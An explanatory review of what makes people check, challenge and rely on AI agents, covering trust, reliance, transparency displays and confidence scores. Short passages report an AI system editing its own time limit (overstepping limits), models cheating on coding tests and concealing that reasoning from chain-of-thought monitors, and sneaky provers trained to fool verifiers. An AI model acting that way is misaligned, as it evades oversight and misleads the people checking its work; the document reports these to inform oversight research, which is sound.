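# What makes people willing to challenge, supervise and work with an AI worker

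## What trust, reliance and oversight mean when an AI does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a code editor or company software. People in offices, laboratories and software teams now give agents multi-step work, direct and check them, and answer for the results. Before AI agents existed, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, spent decades studying the same problem in autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Most of the terms below come from their work.

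Suppose that at the end of the month an accounts clerk asks an agent to reconcile the supplier invoices with the payments that left the bank. The agent opens the ledger, bank records and invoices, matches most items, treats a few small differences as bank charges and returns a table in which every account balances. It also returns a trace, the record of plans, actions, summaries and screenshots that an agent shows its supervisor. During the work, the software also displayed an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it, in this case posting a correction to the ledger. The clerk is the supervisor because she assigned the work, checks it, and can stop, correct or reject it. Although nothing in the table looks wrong, she still has to decide whether to accept it, question it or halt the work.

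Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents hand over discretion as well as action. The clerk never said what to do with a difference of three pounds, so the language model inside the agent settled that when it turned her goal into a plan. Software tools then carried out the plan, so a fault can enter in either the planning or the execution. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past the time limit set by the developers, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

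Definitions of an agent differ between fields, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to choose among them in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They selected 30 products using four tests. The system must work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps (at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment rather than only converse, and cope with vague instructions. A chatbot that explains how to reconcile invoices fails the third test, and its mistakes do harm only if the clerk acts on them, whereas the agent in the example can itself write to the ledger.

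### Five roles for the supervisor

The clerk's options for dealing with a doubtful posting depend on the role the product gives her. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five such roles in order of increasing agent autonomy, meaning how far the design lets an agent run without its user.

As an operator, the clerk does the reconciling and asks the agent to do parts of it, such as finding the invoice that fits a payment. As a collaborator, she plans and divides the work with the agent, and she can edit its part or take it over at any time. As a consultant, she offers her preferences and expertise when the agent asks, while it plans and works for long stretches. She can pause it and request changes, but she may be unable to take over the work herself. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action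 that requires a sign-off. As an observer, she can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that these levels are a design choice, not a measure of how good the agent is. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one do a simple job alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five roles and places them in a line of scales that began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers a rival scale that uses the same words to describe the AI instead of the user. In that scale, an AI "consultant" helps when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is a person the agent turns to.

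The approver is in an awkward position because she holds a formal veto over work she has not followed. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at this level. Passi and Singh make the same complaint about approval prompts, pause buttons and progress reports, which they say give only the appearance of supervision unless people have timely information and a real ability to redirect the agent.

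### Challenging, supervising and collaborating

Passi and Singh define oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise failures and address them. Recognising failures, addressing them and getting useful work out of the agent are separate, so it helps to distinguish three things that a person may be willing to do. Challenging an agent means questioning or rejecting something it has done. Supervising it means continuing to monitor it, whether or not anything seems wrong. Collaborating with it means sharing the work, by giving it tasks and building on what it returns.

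A clerk who rejects every table the AI agent produces and redoes the month's accounts by hand is constantly challenging the agent but not working with it. She is hardly supervising it either, because she never learns which postings were wrong. Her colleague gives the agent half his job and no longer opens the trace of its work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can supervise an AI agent without challenging its mistakes. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a seeded error, a fault that experimenters plant to see whether people find it, and the code still passed the automatic checks. In one task, similar to the clerk's, the code had to reconcile a member's charges into a running total, and the seeded error made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting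 them. Across the 71 tasks with a seeded error and a usable result, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 and fixed the error in 28.

Participants who checked the work but did not fix the fault failed at different stages. In 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five more, people tested for plausible risks that had nothing to do with the fault. In another five they produced evidence that exposed the fault but did not see what it meant, and in four they recognised the fault but failed to repair it. For the refund error, one good test would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. These were short laboratory tasks, and the faults varied greatly in difficulty (participants resolved 75 per cent of the billing faults and 8 per cent of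 those in another task), so the overall rate is a poor guide to what would happen in a real office. Still, most participants were clearly willing to check the work, though many lacked a test that could have given them grounds to challenge it.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they often delegated multi-step work to AI were no more thorough and no better at resolving the hidden faults than the others, though a sample of 36 could easily miss a modest difference. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user described checking an AI system's work at first, then delegating more and supervising less once it had done well.

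### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an agent's output or letting it act. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, since workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. The clerk may trust the agent and still match the invoices by hand because connecting it to the bank records would take longer than the job, or she may distrust it and accept the table anyway because the books close at six.

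People can rely on automation too much or too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gives the standard names for these errors, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. The paper also uses "abuse" for cases where managers and designers automate a function without regard to the effects on the people who work beside it. Lee and See give an example of misuse from 1995, when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a laboratory example of disuse from an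 experiment by Moes and others. After learning that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had, 67 per cent of students chose to ignore its decisions.

Misuse can come from automation complacency or automation bias. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. By the agent's tenth month, for example, a complacent clerk might not open the trace. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. A clerk with this bias might open the trace, find a supplier's statement that contradicts the agent's match, and still accept the match.

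### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Most studies of trust in AI ask people how much they trust it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, reports on a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. But people don't always act as they intend, and their behaviour often doesn't match the trust they report. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of this research, notes several studies that found such a mismatch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adds that, in earlier work, a person's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI assistance.

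People can trust one source more and still rely more on another. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) drew on interviews and on sessions where students thought aloud about answers from AI and from human experts. The students trusted the experts more as sources of knowledge but relied more on the AI, because social barriers kept them from asking the experts. Interviews of this kind can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Still, someone who had only a questionnaire about trust would have predicted that the students relied more on the experts.

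Researchers can measure reliance directly, often with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 from the software and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) notes that studies of explainable AI had used this number to measure trust, and proposes calling it reliance. A weight of 0.5 can be good or bad, depending on whether 60 was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make this their central objection to much of the field. A person who always agrees with an accurate system will score well, but may not have judged any of its advice. They screened 729 search results and kept 22 papers that used objective data to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Of those 22 papers, 20 studied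 novices.

### Two error rates

The remedy is to count right and wrong outputs separately:

- overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

An early study by Dzindolet and colleagues measured the same two errors. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a soldier was hidden there, with an automatic detector's verdict in front of them. They agreed with the detector 27 per cent of the time when it was wrong and overruled it 13 per cent of the time when it was right.

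An invented example shows why one number is not enough. An agent produces 100 outputs, 90 of them right. Supervisor A accepts 88 of the right outputs and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Supervisor B accepts 80 of the right outputs and 3 of the wrong ones. The last column adds someone who accepts every output without reading it.

| | A | B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 10 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
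| Right outputs rejected, of 90 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 30% | 100% |
| Underreliance rate | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| Total cost if every error costs 1 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong output costs 20 | 162 | 70 | 200 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, A does better than B, but no better than the person who never checked. If accepting a wrong output is 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, B does much better. They do equally well when it is 1.6 times as bad (8 × 1.6 + 2 and 3 × 1.6 + 10 both equal 14.8). A's habits may be good enough when the risk is a mistyped internal label, but probably not when it is a payment to the wrong supplier. This calculation leaves out the time each spends checking and the work that a wary supervisor never gives the agent, a form of disuse that neither rate measures.

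The ideal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on an agent where it is reliable and checking or refusing its work where it is not. The clerk might approve routine domestic invoices after a quick look and open every one that involves a refund. Calibration is hard to measure in a real office because nobody has a list of which outputs were right, and a good agent makes few errors. Many experimenters therefore plant known errors in the work. Reviewers who pool such experiments often state the result as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

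Research on automation suggests five ways to bring supervisors closer to that ideal. One is to show the work, on the view that people catch faults when an agent is legible, meaning they can easily tell what it is doing and why, or when it explains its outputs and actions. Another is to match trust to reliability by giving people good evidence of where the agent succeeds and fails. A more economic answer holds that people skip checks when the time and effort outweigh the benefit they expect, so checking must become easier and more worthwhile. Others focus on the workplace and argue that a supervisor who lacks the time, standing or protection to stop an agent will let it run even when she sees a fault. The last answer is to rely less on vigilance, because people are bad at monitoring a mostly reliable machine, and to limit what an agent can do while nobody is watching.

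## The case for showing people how the AI works

The argument for showing the work is that people who can't follow it can only accept it, refuse it or repeat it. Suppose the clerk's agent finds that a payment was £40 larger than the invoice and books the difference as a bank charge. The table balances, so she sees nothing to question. She could redo the reconciliation by hand, but then the agent would have saved her no time. If the trace shows that the agent booked a charge because banks add fees to foreign payments, she can object at once, since she knows the supplier is local.

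Hidden reasoning can also make people reject good work. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier studies in which operators doubted an agent's actions because they could not understand its state or reasons. An agent that shows its goal, reasons and next step should therefore reduce both overreliance and underreliance. If the next step appears early enough, the clerk can also stop a bad posting before it reaches the ledger.

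### Predictable and legible behaviour

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives an exact account of what makes a robot's behaviour easy to read by separating legibility from predictability. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early. When a robot arm reaches for the left of two bottles standing side by side, the straight path is the predictable one, but for much of the reach it fits either bottle. Swinging out to the left is slightly less predictable but makes it obvious which bottle the arm is going for.

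Both definitions assume that observers expect an agent to reach its goal cheaply. In simplified form:

- predictability of a path = exp(−cost of the path)
- legibility of a path = average over time of P(true goal | path so far), with early moments counting most

The observer's estimate of the goal depends on how far the path has strayed from the cheapest route to each possible goal:

- P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

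Here the extra effort is the effort so far, plus the least effort needed to finish, minus the least effort needed from the start. exp(−x) is 1 when x is 0 and shrinks as x grows, so a goal becomes less likely as the path to it takes more extra effort.

The same formulas work for the £40. Suppose the agent is either booking a bank charge or recovering an overpayment, and the clerk thinks the two equally likely. Both jobs require it to open the ledger and the bank record, but only recovering the overpayment requires the supplier's statement, which takes two minutes to read. If the agent is recovering the overpayment and works in the usual order, its first two steps don't help her work out which job it is doing. It could instead open the statement first. That would add half a minute, because it must return to the statement later with the payment reference, whereas an agent booking a charge would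 waste the full two minutes. If the clerk sees the agent open the statement first, she therefore compares exp(−0.5), about 0.61, with exp(−2), about 0.14, and puts the chance that it is recovering the overpayment at 82 per cent.

| Clerk's estimate that the agent is pursuing the overpayment | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 50% | 50% | 88% | 100% | 0.63 |
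| Statement first | 82% | 82% | 82% | 100% | 0.84 |

The last column weights the four steps 4, 3, 2 and 1. The times and weights are invented, so only the direction of the difference matters. The second order is less predictable, because someone who knew the goal would not expect the detour, but it gives the clerk more time to say that she has already claimed the refund.

Exaggerated movement makes a robot's intent easier to read only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a robot's movements could depart from what people expected. Within that limit, exaggeration helped novice observers read the robot's intent, but beyond it the motion confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found signs that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made people more comfortable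 with the robot in a task they did together. The thesis also extends the formalism to deception, since a robot that can compute which movement reveals its goal can also compute which movement suggests a false one. Legible behaviour therefore helps a supervisor only if the designers have made it show the robot's real goal.

### Three levels of transparency

An office agent, unlike the robot arm, can write down what it is doing. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what such an account should contain, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Situation awareness, a term from aviation psychology, means perceiving the elements of a changing situation, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. The model specifies what an agent's display must contain for a person to have this awareness of the agent itself.

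The first level of the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The clerk might see that the agent is about to post £40 to bank charges. The second level adds the reasoning and constraints behind the action. In this case, the bank adds fees to foreign payments, and the agent has classed this supplier as foreign. The third level covers predicted results, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. Here, it would show that the account will balance after the posting, but that the company will never claim the £40 back if it was really an overpayment.

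Not every supervisor needs all the levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome. They also warn that more information gives the operator more to read, and so more work, unless the display does some of the calculation for her.

The report's aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on an agent as much as its reliability warrants. The report states explicitly that people should not expect transparency to raise trust, because a person who sees that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Aiming for calibrated reliance makes the model testable and means a rise in trust scores does not count as evidence of success.

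### Tests with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test. Participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the operator chose between them. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different amount of information in each block. In every block, the agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

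The simplest display showed only the plan. The next one added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The fullest display also marked what was uncertain, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest. The other figures in the table come from subtracting these gains from the rates.

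| | Plan only | Plus reasons | Plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Overreliance rate | 45% | 33% | 19% |
| Underreliance rate | 24% | 13% | 11% |

Each block had three wrong plans and five right ones, so at these rates people made about 2.6 mistakes per block with the simplest display and 1.1 with the fullest. Showing the agent's reasons reduced both kinds of error. Adding the statement of uncertainty led people to reject more of the bad plans, but had almost no effect on how often they accepted good ones. The extra information did not increase response times or workload. People trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest.

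This is strong support for showing the work, though the conditions were favourable. The participants were college students, and the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave them plenty of reason to stay alert. Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Operators could compare the reasons on the screen with their own intelligence messages, much as the clerk can compare the agent's reason with what she knows about the supplier. A language model's account of its own work is not guaranteed to be accurate.

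Later tests gave mixed results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the model's developers, describes a replication by Stowers and others that separated predictions from uncertainty. Performance was again best with the most information, but this time people took longer to respond. In another experiment, with a simulated robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies, predictions helped people understand the mule's reasoning and foresee what it would do, but statements of uncertainty did not help further. Boyce, Chen and colleagues had tested displays for the same kind of robot in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015) and found no significant difference in situation awareness.

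The results that fit this case least well come from *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), in which participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. In the first experiment, adding a reason, such as dense fog ahead, made people less complacent and improved their choices. When the message also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), complacency returned to roughly the level seen with no reason. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, because the fog may have lifted. In the second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then brought little benefit, and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

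Across the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, giving people the AI's reasons generally improved performance, but giving them further information did not reliably do so. There is therefore a better case for showing people particular facts than for showing them as much as possible. It helps the clerk to learn that the agent has classed her supplier as foreign, but a log of every file the agent opened may make that fact hard to find.

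### Explaining why a system makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested a different kind of explanation in three studies with students at Cameron University, using the same kind of soldier detector as in their earlier experiment. The students first assumed the detector was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it performed better than they did. Some students were told that the detector could make mistakes because it looked for human-like shapes, which shading from a tree can resemble. Those students trusted the detector and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

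Advocates of explanation can point out that the students had been rejecting good advice. Watching a machine fail at something that looks easy is alarming, and knowing why it failed helps people keep the failure in proportion. Sceptics can point out that the same explanation also made people more willing to accept advice from the unreliable detectors. An invented case shows how they can both be right. Suppose an explanation leads someone to accept 85 outputs in every 100 instead of 70, without helping her tell right from wrong. Her mistakes are the wrong outputs she accepts and the right ones she rejects. If the system is right 90 times in 100, her mistakes fall from 34 to 22. If it is right only 40 times in 100, they rise from 54 to 57.

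The explanation in these studies described the detector in general, without giving an error rate or identifying which pictures on the screen it had got wrong. Mercado and colleagues' operators saw the reasons for a particular plan and could compare them with a particular message. Whether an explanation addresses the specific case probably matters more than how much is explained. Telling the clerk that agents sometimes confuse charges with overpayments may make her more forgiving, but telling her why the agent called this £40 a charge gives her something to check.

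### Training models to write work that people can check

Displays like these leave the agent's way of working unchanged, but developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model this way on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. The prover earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over repeated rounds the verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker reader could follow.

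The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The same method made work easier to check or errors harder to see, depending on what the designers rewarded. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow, but a model trained that way solved more problems than one also trained to be legible.

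Since then, much of this research has shifted from people reading finished solutions to AI models reading the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one model read another's chain of thought during coding tasks. It caught cheating on the tests far more often than a monitor that saw only the actions and outputs. When they penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it learned under heavy training to keep cheating without writing those thoughts down. Later that year, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this kind of monitoring is useful but fragile, and that developers should check whether new training methods undermine it. Pressure to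 make a chain of thought look good can thus make it less informative to a human supervisor.

### What developers have committed themselves to

Developers have publicly accepted the principle. OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic AI systems lists "legibility of agent activity" among its practices, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to study what agents display. Anthropic's August 2025 framework for safe agents includes transparency in agent behaviour among its principles. In one of its examples, an agent assigned to reduce customer churn starts writing to the facilities team about office layout. This looks absurd until the agent explains that it has linked the lost customers to sales staff who work in noisy rooms. A manager who sees the explanation can ask whether the link is real.

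These statements of principle don't specify how much a supervisor gets to see. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and hid the original. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent's trace typically includes its steps, the reason for each action and links to references. In the Army model's terms, that covers what the agent is doing and much of why. Their description of a trace does not include what the agent expects to result or where it is unsure, which is the information that most helped the operators in Mercado and colleagues' study reject bad plans.

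If this view of supervision is right, people who see more of an agent's process should find more of its errors. Their overreliance rate should fall without a matching rise in underreliance. The gain should be largest where the supervisor knows something the agent does not, as the clerk does about her supplier, and small where she has nothing to compare the agent's reasons with. Experiments with explanations and agent traces can disprove this view, for instance if people who see more of the process become surer of their judgement but accept just as many wrong answers.

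## The case for matching trust to reliability

A clerk who can follow every line of her agent's trace still doesn't have time to check them all, so she needs to know where the agent is likely to be wrong. On this view, a good supervisor has accurate trust, trusting the agent more where it is more reliable. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", since a firm that persuades its staff to trust a poor agent makes them worse supervisors. Accurate trust also affects willingness, because people have no reason to open the trace of an agent they think never errs, or to give work to one they think always does.

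### What trust rests on

Suppose the clerk's agent is good at writing code but bad at reading dates. It writes a short program to match invoices with payments, and the program nearly always works. But suppliers write dates in different ways, and the agent often reads 03/04 as 3 April when an American supplier meant 4 March.

In Lee and See's theory, three kinds of information can support trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it. The clerk has watched dozens of the agent's programs run correctly but has had to correct a string of due dates. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. If she learns that the agent assumes every supplier writes dates with the day first, she can predict which invoices it will get wrong. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether she is using it for that.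 If they built the agent for programmers, they may never have tested it on a payment calendar.

Trust tends to be steadier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one. If the clerk knows only the agent's record, she may lose all trust in it after one bad week, but if she also knows why it gets dates wrong, she can allow for the errors. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. The clerk can work around an agent that swaps day and month on every American invoice, but if it does so only occasionally, she has to doubt every date.

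### How trust can fit an agent, or fail to

In Lee and See's theory, calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If 90 of the agent's 100 outputs are right and the clerk expects about 90 to be right, her trust is well calibrated overall. Resolution is how sharply her trust separates more capable work from less capable work. Suppose 80 of the outputs are pieces of code, of which 78 are right, and 20 are dates, of which 12 are right. A clerk who expects 91 per cent of the code and 86 per cent of the dates to be right has the correct average, but her resolution is low because her expectations differ by only five points while the agent's accuracy differs by nearly 40.

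Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. Without it, a clerk who sees the agent get dates wrong one morning also stops using the agent's programs. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Suppose a batch of American invoices arrives and the agent's date errors jump. A clerk with high temporal specificity checks more that week, without waiting for the monthly average accuracy to fall.

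If the clerk has time to check 20 of the 100 outputs and picks them at random, she can expect to find two of the ten faults. If she checks the 20 dates instead, she finds eight. She may know the agent's overall accuracy exactly in both cases, so most of the benefit of matching trust to reliability comes from resolution and specificity.

Operators of older machines could make this kind of distinction. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A temporary fault reduced trust most immediately afterwards, and trust then slowly recovered. An equation describing this pattern accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in how operators relied on the automation. The distinction is harder to make with an office agent, because the same language model writes the code and reads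 the dates, and both results come in the same confident prose.

### What confidence scores do

A designer could help her by attaching a confidence score to each output. Such a score can be good or bad in two respects, which researchers measure separately:

- calibration error = the gap between stated confidence and the share of outputs that are right, averaged over bands of confidence and weighted by the number of outputs in each
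- AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose 90 of the agent's 100 outputs are right, and it labels every output "90 per cent". Its calibration error is zero, but its AUC is 0.5 because right and wrong outputs get the same label. If it instead labels code 97.5 per cent and dates 60 per cent, the calibration error is still zero and the AUC rises to 0.83 (counting ties as half). The clerk can use the second set of labels, but not the first, to decide which outputs to check.

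Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use such scores. They asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, gaining five cents for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. In each case they gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. Half saw the AI's confidence, given as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. Half had to decide whether to delegate the case to the AI without seeing its answer.

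When the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent, people who saw its confidence score switched to its answer more often than people who didn't. People who saw no score switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence was. The effect was much the same in blind delegation. The scores worked by the standard of calibrated trust, but the final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and for the AI. Participants on their own were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, people had reason to doubt it, but their own guess was no better. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already. Some participants had information on marital status, which the AI lacked, but this made no significant difference to accuracy.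 The experiment had nine people in each of the eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it gives a reason to expect more from the clerk, who can look at the supplier's letterhead when the agent marks a date as doubtful.

A single figure for overall accuracy seems to help less. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Their own accuracy rose substantially once they saw its answers, but only to 49.8 per cent. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent, which would lower a 50 per cent chance of switching to 37 per cent. A supervisor's confidence in her own judgement therefore needs to be accurate too, and a score on the agent's output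 can't correct it.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Office agents usually report in sentences, and people read a lot into small differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4 per cent of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent on "I am certain it's". Most English speakers would call "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" synonyms, yet 16 percentage points separated them.

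Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a larger test of such phrases in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Participants could consult any other source. The engine answered only half the questions correctly. For one group, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

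The first-person wording made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. They also gave more correct answers than people who saw no expression of doubt. According to an exploratory analysis, they did better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

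Kim and colleagues attached the phrase expressing doubt to right and wrong answers alike, so it didn't help people tell which answers were wrong. The gain probably came from making people more careful in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong and other sources are easy to check. With an agent that is right nine times in ten, random doubt would mostly lead the clerk to recheck good work, so the agent needs to express doubt about the outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

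Language models have some information about which of their answers are likely to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers and saw the model's explanation but not the probability it had assigned. In the first experiment, the models wrote their explanations in their usual style.

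| AUC for telling right answers from wrong | Model's probability | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did little better than chance at identifying the models' wrong answers, although the models' own probabilities helped indicate which were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were old, and the experimenters chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so low-confidence answers would be less common in ordinary use.

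A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and the certainty of its wording. Readers trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and trusted a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence least. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with the bare statement (0.57). A clerk who gets a full paragraph about each doubtful match may believe more of the matches without judging them any better.

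Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its internal probability, by keeping only the judgements where the two agreed. Participants' estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated, and they could better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to correct the model when they doubted it. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model was right in 39 per cent.

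How finely a display marks uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four displays, including one that marked uncertainty for each token (a word or part of one). People who saw the token display agreed with the AI significantly more often, and were more confident in their own answers than people whose display marked uncertainty by relation. Participants' stated confidence in the AI's responses was about the same under all four displays, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

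### People who give up on a good algorithm

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who trust AI too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found people trusting algorithms too little, in five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first study, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well business students had done. First, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

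The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

This result counts against the idea that showing people a system's record will make their trust accurate. Participants with good evidence of relative performance made worse choices than people with none. A clerk who sees the agent misdate three out of 50 invoices may stop using it even though she misdates five herself, and showing her both figures may not change her mind.

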